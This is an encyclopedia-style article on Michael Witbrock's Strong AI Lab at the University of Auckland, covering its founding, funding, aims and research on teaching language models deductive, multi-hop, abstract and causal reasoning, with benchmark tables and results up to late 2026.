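# Michael Witbrock's Strong AI Lab at the University of Auckland

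## Why Witbrock founded the lab, 2019–2020

The Strong AI Lab (SAIL) is a research group at the University of Auckland, New Zealand, that works on getting artificial intelligence (AI) to reason. The computer scientist Michael Witbrock founded it in 2019 as the Broad AI Lab, and it now works within the university's NAOInstitute, which studies natural, artificial and organisational intelligence. According to Witbrock's staff profile, the group works at the intersection of machine learning, reasoning and natural language understanding. The university says the lab also aims to make increasingly powerful AI as beneficial to society as possible.

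Witbrock had been interested in machine reasoning for a long time, much of which he spent at Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984, hoping to give a computer common sense by writing it down. Staff entered facts and rules by hand in a formal language (one rule is that every animal with a backbone has a mother), and a program called an inference engine combined them to derive answers. By 2017 the collection held about 24.5 million statements. Critics such as the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos, who called the project a "catastrophic failure", thought Cyc would always need more of them.

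At Cycorp, Witbrock led research on programs that reasoned automatically and explained their solutions in English. He later founded a company whose AI assistants learned by asking people questions during the day, and then moved to IBM Research, where he worked on combining learning with reasoning. A learning system picks up skills from examples, so nobody has to write them down, but it does not automatically produce explicit steps like those that let a person check Cyc's conclusions. The Auckland lab set out to combine learning from examples with reasoning that people could check.

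### The appointment and the $4 million

In June 2019 the University of Auckland announced that Witbrock, a New Zealander who had spent much of his career overseas, had joined as a professor of computer science and would run a new Broad AI Lab. The post came through Entrepreneurial Universities, a government fund for recruiting academics with commercial experience from abroad. According to Rotherham's *Govt invests $35 mln to attract world-leading university entrepreneurs to NZ* (2016), the university had initiated the scheme. In the announcement the education minister, Chris Hipkins, said the government was "investing approximately $4 million to fund research in this area", but Computerworld noted that he did not say how much would go to Auckland.

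The full $4 million probably went to Witbrock's programme. The Tertiary Education Commission's *Entrepreneurial Universities* (2017), a call for applications to the fund's second round, offered up to $1 million a year for each academic's research programme, usually for three or four years, so a four-year award could reach $4 million. The university had to match the money. The timing also fits, since applications closed in February 2018 and a recruit normally had a year from approval to start work in New Zealand. The commission's official list of awards, also titled *Entrepreneurial Universities*, has nine entries, and Witbrock's is the only one under artificial intelligence. The closest other award is for a University of Waikato programme on analysing big data in real time. The list gives no amounts, so this remains an inference.

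Qiming Bao gives a larger figure for the commission's grant to the lab, NZ$9.6 million, in *Work & Project Experience*, a CV that covers doctoral work there from 2020 to 2025. That total very likely includes the university's own share. The Tertiary Education Commission's *Funding and payments*, a later statement of the rules, sets a ceiling of $1.5 million a year. Witbrock's award closed at the end of 2024, so even six full years at the maximum would come to only $9 million. ChannelLife's *$10 million project launched to foster kiwi 3D printing startups* (2018) similarly reported a joint sum from government and university for another Auckland recruit, Olaf Diegel.

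The government's contribution could pay for research and work with industry, but not for overheads or capital costs. If an existing university employee joined such a programme, the university had to pay their salary from its own contribution, according to the Tertiary Education Commission's *Information from the Request for Funding Applications (RFA) in 2018*.

The fund existed to bring start-ups and commercially useful research out of universities, and the lab could contribute to that. *Leveraging data science and artificial intelligence*, a brochure from the university's commercial arm, UniServices, offered companies near-term advances in processing text, diagrams and tables. Witbrock's own reasons for taking the job were much broader.

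### Arguments and hopes

In *Why it's ideal to delegate complex tasks to AI*, an opinion piece from August 2019, Witbrock argued mainly that some problems are too complex for people to handle well alone. People can hold few concepts in mind at once and are slow to communicate them. That is good enough for everyday life, but biology, economies, large software systems and social networks involve so many interacting causes that people oversimplify them and make mistakes. In medicine, he argued, an AI system able to consider the whole medical literature, comparable patients' records and the genomes of patient and pathogen could help a medical team design a treatment for one person's exact case, with the human experts supplying local knowledge and care. In *AI for everyone and the end of work as we know it*, a University of Auckland profile from April 2020, he described the same limit as a bandwidth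 problem. Researchers miss possible medical advances, he said, because they cannot keep up with the literature in their own field, and around 3 million articles are added each year across all fields.

This argument assumes that attention is the main bottleneck. Reading everything will not supply the answer if nobody has run the decisive experiment or if the published results are wrong. The argument also assumes a machine that can reason reliably about what it reads, and building one was the lab's research problem in 2019. Complexity is a good reason to want such a machine, but not evidence that one was close to being built.

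Witbrock also argued that AI and robots could make up for New Zealand's small size. He wrote that the country is as complex as other societies but may have one expert or none where a large country may have 100, and that it lacks a labour pool that can respond quickly to changing needs, in work from software engineering to fruit picking. For AI to fill these gaps, expertise in the form of software has to be cheap to copy, and New Zealand has to get access to it on decent terms. Even then, this is a stronger argument for using AI than for researching it, because a country short of experts could buy its systems from abroad.

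Witbrock argued for doing some of the work at home because he saw New Zealand as a good place to learn how to use AI for social wellbeing and how to limit its risks. He pointed to the country's unusual mix of social inclusion, quick adoption of technology, and technical and financial capability, and to its history of early reform, including votes for women. In the 2020 profile he added that public health care and a welfare net let young New Zealanders take business risks that would ruin many Americans. His case assumes, by analogy, that a country good at past reforms will be good at this one, though Witbrock himself called New Zealand's efforts to mitigate colonisation very imperfect. It also assumes that lessons from a country of five million will be useful to the much larger countries where companies build most AI.

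Witbrock also expressed hopes in the 2019 texts, and mostly presented them as hopes. He told the university he "would really like to see" New Zealand at the forefront when AI comes near its potential. He also said that machines as smart as people, or smarter, "must be for the good of humankind", and gave this belief as one of his reasons for taking the post. The university reported the belief more strongly, as a conviction that AI must and will be a force for good, in reply to fears about robotic weapons. That version adds a prediction to his demand, but neither text explains how people would get a machine more capable than its makers to serve them.

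The AI for Good foundation, which Witbrock helped to start in 2015, does not quite fill that gap. Computerworld described it as dealing with issues where scientific research, social impact and sustainable development meet. That means applying AI to worthwhile problems, and a very capable system could still do harm while solving one.

In August 2019 Witbrock wrote that AI should supply missing expertise without threatening the material, social and psychological benefits that people get from their jobs. By April 2020 his position had hardened. He said that the purpose of AI is to teach computers to do everything people do, including the work of professors and reporters, and that anyone who expects new kinds of work to replace the old has misunderstood the goal. The two statements are compatible only if society finds another way to provide the benefits of jobs. Witbrock thought society would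 have to do this by valuing people for themselves, whether or not they are useful, which he called "the disruptive concept". He did not say how that would come about.

### Broad AI, strong AI and the mission

The lab's first name came from IBM Research, where Witbrock's colleague Bowen Zhou coined the term "broad AI" for AI that can apply what it has learned to many new and complex tasks, rather than one narrow skill. The 2020 profile notes that programs already played chess better than any person, but no single program was both great at chess and able to look for a cure for cancer. The term was used loosely. In the August 2019 piece, Witbrock expected "broad, and then general, AI", as if broad AI were a stage on the way to general AI, while the profile equates the two and quotes him defining broad AI as able to do all the thinking that humans do.

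Witbrock wrote that nobody can say with confidence when machines will manage broad, knowledgeable reasoning, because humans are the only examples and so nobody knows how difficult it is. He was almost certain that it would take less than 156 years, the time since Samuel Butler had written to the Christchurch *Press* about the evolution of machines, and thought it would probably take much less.

At its founding the lab's social aim was to "maximise the societal benefit of broadly competent AI". The current staff profile gives the aim as "the best social and civilizational impacts of increasingly powerful AI", and the NAOInstitute's *Affiliated Research Groups* has a shorter version that omits "civilizational". An undated biography on AMiner, a site that collects researchers' profiles, also includes a promise of near-term benefit to New Zealand's entrepreneurs and businesses, which is the version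 closest to what the government had paid for. Between 2019 and the current profile, "broadly competent" became "increasingly powerful", and "benefit" became "impacts", which can be good or bad. The addition of "civilizational" also enlarged the scale. These changes in wording may not reflect a change in the lab's programme.

The lab's change of name is hard to date. The university was still writing "Broad AI Laboratory" in April 2020. The University of Auckland's *The architects of AI* (December 2024) uses "Strong AI Lab" as an established name, so the change may have come years earlier. Bao's CV uses the new name for a project that began in February 2020, but Bao compiled the CV in 2025 or later and could have applied the name retrospectively. The staff profile still includes a call for doctoral students under the old name. None of these texts gives a reason for the change.

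"Strong AI" has an older meaning in philosophy, which has little to do with the lab's. John Searle introduced the term in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* for the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" (quoted in *Scientists in silico?*, 2017). Weak AI is the view that computers are useful tools for studying minds. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) describes the contrast as the difference between realising mental states in a computer and merely simulating them. Searle rejected the strong claim. He imagined a person in a room who answers messages by following written instructions for manipulating symbols they do not understand, and argued that a computer running a program does not understand its symbols either.

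Many engineers use "strong AI" to refer to capability instead. *Developmental Network Two, Its Optimality, and Emergent Turing Machines* (Weng, Zheng and Wu, 2022) describes the goal of strong AI as a machine whose intellectual capability is functionally equal to a human's. The lab uses the term in a similar way. The research interests listed under "Strong AI" on the staff profile include reasoning with natural language, question answering and teaching deep learning systems to reason, and none of them concerns consciousness. On Searle's argument, a machine could pass every test the lab might set and still understand nothing. People still confuse the two meanings, and *Scientists in silico?* itself explains Searle's "strong" as "general-purpose".

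### The technical aim of 2019

In the August 2019 piece, Witbrock described the lab's research as giving computers the ability to break problems down, solve the parts, and remember what they learned for use on new problems. For example, such a system might be asked whether the author of "Darwin among the Machines", a letter of 1863, was alive when New Zealand women won the vote. It would find the author (Samuel Butler), his dates (1835 to 1902), and the year of the vote (1893), and answer yes because the year falls between the dates. If it were then asked whether a certain composer lived to see the first aeroplane, it could reuse the same plan with new facts, which a program that had stored only the answer about Butler could not do.

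The call for doctoral students in the University of Auckland's *Professor Michael Witbrock* explains why the lab thought this was missing. It divides intelligence roughly into a fast, largely unconscious system that perceives and reacts, and a slow, deliberate one that plans, combines and evaluates. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on examples, had made great progress on the fast kind, in vision, speech and game playing, but each advance had perfected a particular skill. Symbolic AI, the field Cyc belongs to, had traditionally dealt with the slow kind, and the lab proposed to join the two.

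One way to do so, outlined in the 2020 profile, was to treat careful, step-by-step reasoning as a game. The moves are inferences: deduction, which draws conclusions that must be true if the given facts and rules are true; induction, which generalises from cases; and abduction, which looks for the best explanation of something observed. The comparison is appealing because programs had already become superhuman at games with clear rules. It holds only where the moves can be spelled out, and the profile's claim is limited to some types of inference.

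The lab differed most clearly from Cyc in where its knowledge should come from. In his call for students, Witbrock treated knowledge as whatever speeds up learning a new task, and natural language as the main store of it. Cyc's staff had translated this knowledge into logic by hand, but the lab wanted machines to reason over the text itself, which led it to language models. A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. Given "The capital of New Zealand is", it assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the word that actually follows, here "Wellington", more likely. Training on a vast amount of text produces a system that can write and answer questions. Most such models are Transformers, a design whose attention mechanism lets the network learn which parts of its input matter most for the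 task.

This kind of training rewards a model for producing likely text, but a likely sentence may not logically follow from the facts before it. In April 2020 the university said current AI was capable only of "very shallow and unreliable reasoning", such as extracting an answer from a Wikipedia passage. It gave the lab the task of making inference from text more reliable and precise.

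## Teaching language models to reason from written rules, 2020–2024

Much of the lab's work on inference from text concerned deductive reasoning. Researchers often test it with small puzzles in plain English, such as this one:

- Anne is rough.
- Cold people are rough.
- Rough people are young.
- All young people are cold.

The model must answer whether the statement "Anne is cold" is true. Anne is rough and rough people are young, so Anne is young. All young people are cold, so Anne is cold. This chain uses two rules, so the question has depth 2. The rule that cold people are rough is not used, because it does not show that rough people are cold. A model that linked "rough" with "cold" only because they appear in the same sentence would still answer "true", so a correct answer does not prove that the model reasoned correctly.

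Deeper questions are harder because the text does not contain the intermediate conclusions. The model has to work out that Anne is young before it can use the rule about young people. Errors can also build up. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would get five steps in a row right only 77% of the time. An average score can hide this weakness. The puzzle about Anne comes from PARARULES, a collection that Peter Clark, Oyvind Tafjord and Kyle Richardson introduced in 2020. It has about 157,000 training examples at depth 1 and only 7,325 at depth 5.

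### Longer chains and shuffled rules

In *Multi-Step Deductive Reasoning Over Natural Language*, Bao, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested how well a model handles reasoning chains longer than those it was trained on. This is an out-of-distribution test, meaning that the test problems differ systematically from the training problems. They used RoBERTa-Large, a Transformer already trained on a large amount of general text. They also wrote a program to generate puzzles about people and animals, and used it to build PARARULE-Plus, a dataset with about 90,000 training examples at each depth from 2 to 5. The table gives RoBERTa-Large's percentage accuracy on PARARULES questions.

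| Training data | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARARULES to depth 2 | 94.3 | 93.3 | 56.2 | 48.1 | 45.2 |
| The same, plus PARARULE-Plus | 87.7 | 86.8 | 77.1 | 67.5 | 66.1 |
| PARARULES to depth 3 | 90.7 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 86.3 | 85.6 |
| PARARULES to depth 5 | 90.9 | 90.2 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 93.3 |
| The same, plus PARARULE-Plus | 88.1 | 83.9 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 93.4 |

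After training on chains of at most two rules, the model did little better than a coin toss on chains of three. It had probably learned patterns that work for short chains rather than a procedure it could repeat, since errors that build up step by step would not produce so steep a fall. Adding three-rule chains to the training data raised accuracy on five-rule chains to 86%, so some of what the model learned from them did carry over to longer chains.

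Adding PARARULE-Plus to the training data helped most when the original data contained no long chains of rules. PARARULE-Plus itself includes chains of up to five rules, so the model was not generalising to longer chains than it had trained on. Even with that training, it answered only 66% of the five-rule PARARULES questions correctly. When the original data already covered every chain length, adding PARARULE-Plus made almost no difference on five-rule questions and lowered accuracy on questions that needed one to four rules.

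Wording also affected accuracy. PARARULES includes questions that people rewrote in more natural English, with phrases such as "often" and "a bit". A model trained on chains of up to three rules got 58% of these right, and 96% when its training included rewritten examples.

Bao and colleagues also built a smaller network for the task, adapting an earlier design called DeepLogic. It starts from the question, weighs each rule for relevance, updates a running summary, and repeats, so each pass can in principle handle one step of the reasoning. A new way of weighing the rules raised accuracy on PARARULES by an average of 7.8 percentage points over the DeepLogic version. RoBERTa-Large was still more accurate on PARARULES, where it scored 96.7% on questions of up to five steps, compared with 87.9% for the smaller network.

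The smaller network did better in a test with shuffled rules. Both models were trained on another collection of puzzles, CONCEPTRULES V1, in which the rules always came in the same order, and both scored above 99% on similar puzzles. On a version with shuffled rules, RoBERTa-Large fell to 50.3% and the smaller network to 74.7%. Bao and colleagues concluded that RoBERTa-Large had relied on the order of the rules. That is plausible, but the shuffled version also had about ten times as many entities, so unfamiliar vocabulary may explain part of the drop. When the models were trained on the shuffled version and tested on the simpler one, RoBERTa-Large scored higher, 92.7% to 85.1%.

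### Rewriting sentences by the laws of logic

A model that makes mistakes when the wording changes might improve if it trained on many logically equivalent sentences with different wording. Writing such sentences by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers looked for ways to generate them. In *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2022) presented LReasoner, a system that used templates. In *Abstract Meaning Representation-Based Logic-Driven Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning*, Bao, Peng and colleagues (2023) replaced the templates with a graph of each sentence's meaning.

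For example, a parser, itself a trained language model, turns the sentence "If Alan is kind, then Bob is clever" into an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose labelled links are the relations between them. One link marks "Alan is kind" as the condition for "Bob is clever". A program then applies the law of contraposition, under which "if A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A", by swapping the two halves of the graph and adding a negation marker to each. A second language model turns the new graph back into English as "Alan isn't kind if Bob isn't clever."

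The program makes a false partner by adding or removing a negation, which here gives "Alan isn't kind if Bob is clever." It also handles three other laws: "If A, then B" becomes "not A or B", "A and B" becomes "B and A", and a double negation cancels out. For double negation, the program uses antonyms to avoid clumsy sentences, so "the bald eagle is strong" becomes "the bald eagle is not weak". An eagle can be neither strong nor weak, so these two sentences are not strictly equivalent, and the training data contained a few errors as a result.

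The model next learns to tell true partners from false ones. For each original sentence, training reduces the quantity

loss = −log [ e^h(+) / (e^h(+) + e^h(−)) ],

where h(+) measures how similar the model's internal representations of the original and its equivalent are, and h(−) does the same for the original and the false partner. If the two similarities are equal, the loss is about 0.69. It approaches zero as the equivalent sentence moves closer and the false one further away. Bao and colleagues trained on 14,962 such pairs and then trained the model further on the exam questions it would face.

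Those questions came from ReClor, which has 6,138 multiple-choice questions from admission tests for American business and law schools, and LogiQA, which draws on China's civil service examination. According to one ReClor passage, people without keyboarding skills cannot use a computer, and people who cannot use a computer cannot write essays on a word processor. The right answer is that anyone who can write essays on a word processor has some keyboarding skills, which follows from combining the two rules and taking the contrapositive.

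The table shows test accuracy in per cent. DeBERTaV2 is a pretrained Transformer similar to RoBERTa.

| Model | ReClor | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV2 | 70.5 | 39.6 |
| with pairs from LReasoner's templates | 70.7 | 28.5 |
| with pairs from random edits to the graph | 75.9 | 30.1 |
| with pairs from the logical laws | 77.6 | 39.9 |
| GPT-4 | 89.6 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4 with logical rewrites in the prompt | 90.2 | 58.1 |

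Most of DeBERTaV2's seven-point gain on ReClor also appeared with random edits, so the logical laws may account for only about two points. Even the seven-point gain is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for plain DeBERTaV2 over three training runs was 61% to 80%. RoBERTa-Large's smaller gain on ReClor, from 53.2% to 56.9%, was better established because the confidence intervals did not overlap.

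The clearest evidence that models learned the equivalences comes from PARARULE-Plus. Bao and colleagues rewrote the rules of its two-step puzzles into equivalent forms. A model trained on their pairs got 99.7% right, compared with 74.0% for one trained on pairs from LReasoner's templates. But unlike exam passages, these puzzles closely resemble the training sentences.

For OpenAI's GPT-4, the researchers changed only the prompt, adding logically equivalent versions of the passage and the options. In the keyboarding question, the rewritten right answer follows directly from the passage, so the model has one less step to work out. The 90.2% score was the highest on ReClor's public leaderboard at the time.

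These scores are from 2023 models, and are a poor guide to how the much stronger models of 2026 would do on either set. Even in 2023, ReClor had less than ten points left for improvement, while LogiQA had far more. Researchers still used both in 2025 to test smaller pretrained models. *LFC-DA* (2025), for example, describes a related method that searches systematically through logical formulas and has a language model turn them into training text.

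### Altered exam questions

High exam scores did not show whether the models were reasoning or had picked up habits that suit multiple-choice tests. Bao, Gendron and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested this by changing the answer options but not the passages. In one version they shuffled the options, which would detect a model that remembered the position of the right answer. In another they replaced the right answer with "none of the other options is correct", which would detect a model that picks whatever looks most like an answer. A third version combined the two changes. They used questions from ReClor, LogiQA and LogiQAv2, a later edition of LogiQA with more questions.

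| Model and question set | Original | Shuffled | Replaced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ReClor | 87.4 | 84.1 | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4, LogiQA | 43.2 | 52.8 | 10.1 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4, LogiQAv2 | 52.3 | 26.2 | 17.3 | 16.9 |
| GPT-3.5, ReClor | 57.0 | 57.3 | 19.2 | 18.5 |
| DeBERTaV2 with logical pairs, ReClor | 81.2 | 81.2 | 33.6 | 33.6 |

With the right answer replaced, GPT-4 scored well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it systematically chose wrong options rather than guessing. Shuffling the options did not affect DeBERTaV2's score because it scores each option separately.

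Bao and colleagues suspected that the GPT models had been trained on the older question sets. The shuffling results do not fit well with memorised answer positions, which would have made GPT-4's scores fall more on the older sets than on LogiQAv2, which came out too late to be in its training data. Instead, GPT-4 lost only three points on ReClor and gained almost ten on LogiQA, while its score halved on LogiQAv2.

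Replacing the right answers is also an imperfect test. It leaves no right answer when a question asks what must be true, but some exam questions ask for the best option available. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey by Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a question that asks for the most serious flaw in a study of astrology and personality. Removing the best option from such a question arguably makes the second-best correct. However, this is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 87% to 15%.

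Training on altered questions recovered some of the lost accuracy. Bao and colleagues took Alpaca-7B, a small open model based on Meta's LLaMA, and altered half of its training questions in both ways. Accuracy on questions with both changes rose from 15% to 79% on LogiQAv2 and from 23% to 66% on LogiQA, but fell from 27% to 16% on ReClor. Accuracy on questions that were only shuffled did not improve on any of the three sets, and on LogiQA it dropped from 35% to 5%. The model may have learned to choose the "none of the other options" answer wherever it appeared, which requires no reasoning about the passage.

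Adding logical rewrites to the prompt had a much larger effect on GPT-4. Its accuracy on ReClor questions with both changes rose from 13.1% to 87.7%, almost exactly its score on the original questions. Such a complete recovery is surprising because the method had added less than one point on the unaltered test. Bao and colleagues do not make clear whether they rewrote the altered options or the original ones. If they rewrote the original options, they would have put the deleted right answer back into the prompt.

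Later studies with newer models and cleaner designs support the general worry. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that even strong models often give different answers to logically equivalent inputs. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) edited the logical operators in problems and found that models of every size and family tested were inconsistent in following the consequences of those edits. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) attributes lower scores on altered benchmarks to a lack of robustness or to overfitting to public datasets.

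### Questions that need outside facts

Many ordinary questions, unlike rule puzzles and exam passages, do not include all the information needed to answer them. Zhenyun Deng and Tim Hartill, two other doctoral students listed on the NAOInstitute's *Our Team* page, worked on such questions.

*Interpretable AMR-Based Question Decomposition for Multi-hop Question Answering* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for splitting a question that needs several facts into simpler ones. One example asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The method turns the question into a graph of its meaning and cuts the graph at the unknown woman. An ordinary question-answering model first finds who played the part (Shirley Temple), and the system puts her name into the remaining question. On HotpotQA, a set of questions of this kind,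 the method scored 78.4 on F1, a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, compared with 68.2 and 73.4 for two earlier splitting methods using the same answering model. A person can also read the intermediate questions to see where an answer went wrong.

Each HotpotQA question came with ten paragraphs. In *Teaching Smaller Language Models To Generalise To Unseen Compositional Questions*, Hartill, Tan and colleagues (2023) instead searched all of English Wikipedia, and they tested mainly on question sets that their model had not trained on. They wanted a system that could run cheaply and without an internet connection, so their answering model had only 440 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. A model that small cannot store many facts, so the retrieved text has to supply them.

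The retriever works in up to four rounds. In each round, it finds paragraphs related to the question, scores their sentences and keeps at most five. It adds the paragraphs containing those sentences to the query for the next round, which lets it find a paragraph that has little in common with the original question. The answering model then reads the question with the best set of sentences and their neighbours.

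Retrieved text often does not settle a question. For "Do teenagers always rebel against their parents?", a sentence linking good relationships with parents to less risky behaviour is relevant but not conclusive. Hartill and colleagues therefore compared a baseline model trained on 79 tasks with one trained on those and 14 more, which paired each question with retrieved text that could be complete, partial or useless. They wanted to teach the model to weigh incomplete evidence and ignore irrelevant text, which goes beyond strict deduction.

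On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", the extra training raised accuracy with retrieved text from 54.9% to 58.8%, about the same as the 58.5% scored by OPT, a model with 175 billion parameters. Neither score was good, since guessing gives 50% and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM reached 73.9% with five worked examples in its prompt. When Hartill and colleagues gave their baseline short notes containing the necessary facts, it scored 72.8%. The small model could evidently combine facts presented compactly, so much of the difficulty lay in finding and condensing them.

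The extra training lowered the model's F1 on Musique, whose questions chain together two to four facts, from 60.8 to 43.8 when the correct paragraphs were supplied. The cause was Musique's own training questions. The 19,938 questions have only 2,057 different answers, and the model had memorised answers to questions of similar form. Asked about the spouse of "the Green performer", it named Anna Gordy Gaye, the answer to several training questions about spouses. Without the added Musique examples, F1 rose to 62.4. Arithmetic skills also transferred poorly to IIRC, where answers depend on several documents. Even with the right text supplied, the model scored 2.9 on questions with numerical answers, compared with 67.4 after training on IIRC's own questions.

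A follow-up paper, *Answering Unseen Questions With Smaller Language Models* (Hartill, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2023), added another source of facts to the retrieved text that the small model read: a short explanation for each question, written by a larger language model. Because the larger models sometimes generated false statements, the team also trained a separate model to score both sources for relevance and truth. Their best single answering model improved from 63.6% to 72.7% on a test of common sense and from 31.6 to 52.1 F1 on school science, but only from 58.9% to 61.7% on StrategyQA and from 25.5 to 27.3 F1 on IIRC. The explanations helped most with general knowledge that Wikipedia seldom states outright. One of the two models that wrote them had 13 billion parameters and could run on a large consumer graphics card, so the whole system could still work offline.

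## Abstract reasoning and causality, 2023–2025

Abstract reasoning problems, unlike the puzzles about Anne, don't give the model the rules. It sees a few solved examples, works out the general pattern and applies it to a new case. Gaël Gendron, then a student at Auckland, studied this with Bao, Witbrock and Gillian Dobbie, another Auckland computer scientist. In *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023), they tested nine general-purpose models on seven sets of problems and concluded that none did well. That was fair for the models of 2023, but it no longer describes the best ones. By late 2026, AI systems had nearly solved a harder version of the test on which GPT-4 had done worst.

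### The 2023 tests

That test was ARC, which the researcher François Chollet devised in 2019. Each task shows a few grids before and after a hidden transformation, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. Gendron and colleagues fed the grids to the models as arrays of numbers. Other problems used lists, including one that swaps the first two items with the next two, so 5, 8, 2, 6, 1 becomes 2, 6, 5, 8, 1. ACRE and RAVEN consist of pictures, so the researchers described them in words and made a second version in symbols.

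The table shows accuracy in per cent and uses the worded versions of ACRE and RAVEN. Text-Davinci-3 is a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and Zephyr-7B is a small open model.

| Test | What the model must work out | GPT-4 | Text-Davinci-3 | Zephyr-7B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | How one grid becomes another | 11.9 | 10.5 | 1.5 | – |
| BIG-Bench-F | How one list becomes another | 51.4 | 40.4 | 29.2 | – |
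| Evals-S | How a list of numbers becomes words | 30.4 | 31.4 | 4.3 | – |
| PVR | Which items in a list matter, and what to do with them | 17.7 | 22.8 | 20.9 | – |
| RAVEN, open answer | Which figure comes next | 41.0 | 34.3 | 0.9 | – |
| RAVEN, eight options | The same | 69.7 | 46.1 | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| ACRE | Which objects switch on a light | 27.2 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 33 |
| Evals-P | Which of two words goes with a set of letters | 62.5 | 56.0 | 50.4 | 50 |

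Some scores are below chance because the models wrote their answers freely, and any reply that matched none of the options counted as wrong. The results vary more than the paper's title suggests. GPT-4 scored far above chance on the version of RAVEN with answer options, and its score on ACRE rose from 27.2% to 51.2% when symbols replaced the words.

The researchers then tried several ways to improve the models' scores. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its steps before answering, mostly left scores unchanged or lowered them. GPT-4 fell from 69.7% to 59.6% on RAVEN with options. Asking for a program that would produce the answer also lowered most scores. The programs nearly always ran, but they implemented the wrong pattern. Giving 16 examples instead of four did help the two strongest models on BIG-Bench-F, where they reached about 60%.

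Fine-tuning (further training on the task itself) had the largest effect. It raised the score of Meta's LLaMA2-7B from 13.5% to 97.7% on RAVEN questions with one figure in each picture. On out-of-distribution tests written in words, the fine-tuned model scored 55.7% on pictures with four figures and 53.6% on pictures with one figure inside another. When symbols replaced the words, its score on the second kind was only 8.5%. Gendron and colleagues took this to mean that the model had not learned to combine abstract rules. But before fine-tuning it had scored 7.3% and 0% on the two tests in words, so a good deal of what it learned carried over.

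They concluded that the models understood the instructions but could not recognise unfamiliar patterns, and suggested that models trained to predict text lack something fundamental. Yun (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, reproduced the poor scores and added experiments, but argued that the evidence supported a more nuanced conclusion. Yun pointed out that if language models cannot reason abstractly, developers need to fundamentally change how they build AI.

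### What models could do by late 2026

Yi-Chia Chen's system won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-2, one of ARC's two successors, with a score of 91.25%. The previous year's winner scored 24.03%, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Chen's system ran offline on hidden questions, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), so it could not look up the answers. Chen built it for the contest, whereas the 2023 study tested general models with a simple prompt, so the two results are not directly comparable.

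General models made their fastest progress on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games with no stated rules or goal. A score of 100% means finishing every level with no more actions than a human baseline. The best verified score rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the software and 70.3% in the standard set-up, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

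Gendron and colleagues recommended program induction (searching for a program that explains the examples), and later results have supported this advice more than their diagnosis. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's mechanism as a program, test it against what had happened so far, and plan with it. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model's weights. In 2023, asking models for programs had mostly made their results worse, so the later models were evidently much better at finding the right program.

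AI systems had also proved major open conjectures. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Faisal also mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge, working with Claude. It is hard to see how a system could prove such results without recognising new abstract patterns.

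In 2026, *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* and *Beyond Surface Forms* used altered logic problems and found that reliability is still a problem. Changing the software around GPT-6.2 Astra shifted its ARC-AGI-3 score by 30 points. The ARC-AGI organisers are now preparing a fourth test, on inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones.

### Why the group turned to causality

In 2023 the drop in performance on unfamiliar pictures suggested to the Auckland group that models were relying on correlations that happened to hold in their training data. Such correlations can fail when conditions change. For example, a barometer's reading usually falls before rain, so a system that learned only this correlation would usually predict rain well. But if someone carried the barometer up a mountain, the reading would fall and the system would wrongly predict rain. The causes of rain would be unchanged,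 so a system that had learned them would not make this mistake. In *Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?*, Gendron, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) proposed designing a language model to learn causal mechanisms.

A causal model describes which variables influence which, and how. Researchers can use it to answer three types of question, each harder than the last. Observational questions are about what to expect after seeing something, such as a low barometer reading. Interventional questions are about what would happen if someone changed something, such as by moving the barometer's needle. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different.

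Suppose that Y = 2X + U, where U stands for everything else that affects Y. In one case X was 3 and Y was 7. What would Y have been if X had been 1?

1. Infer the background (researchers call this abduction). Since 7 = 2 × 3 + U, U must be 1.
2. Change the cause (intervention). Set X to 1 and leave U alone.
3. Predict the result (prediction). Y would have been 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

Without the first step, the best answer would be 2 + U with U unknown. The observed case supplies the missing number. Often it only narrows down the background, and the general formula then averages over the possibilities:

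P(Y | do(x), x′, y′) = Σ P(Y | do(x), u) × P(u | x′, y′), summed over all values of u.

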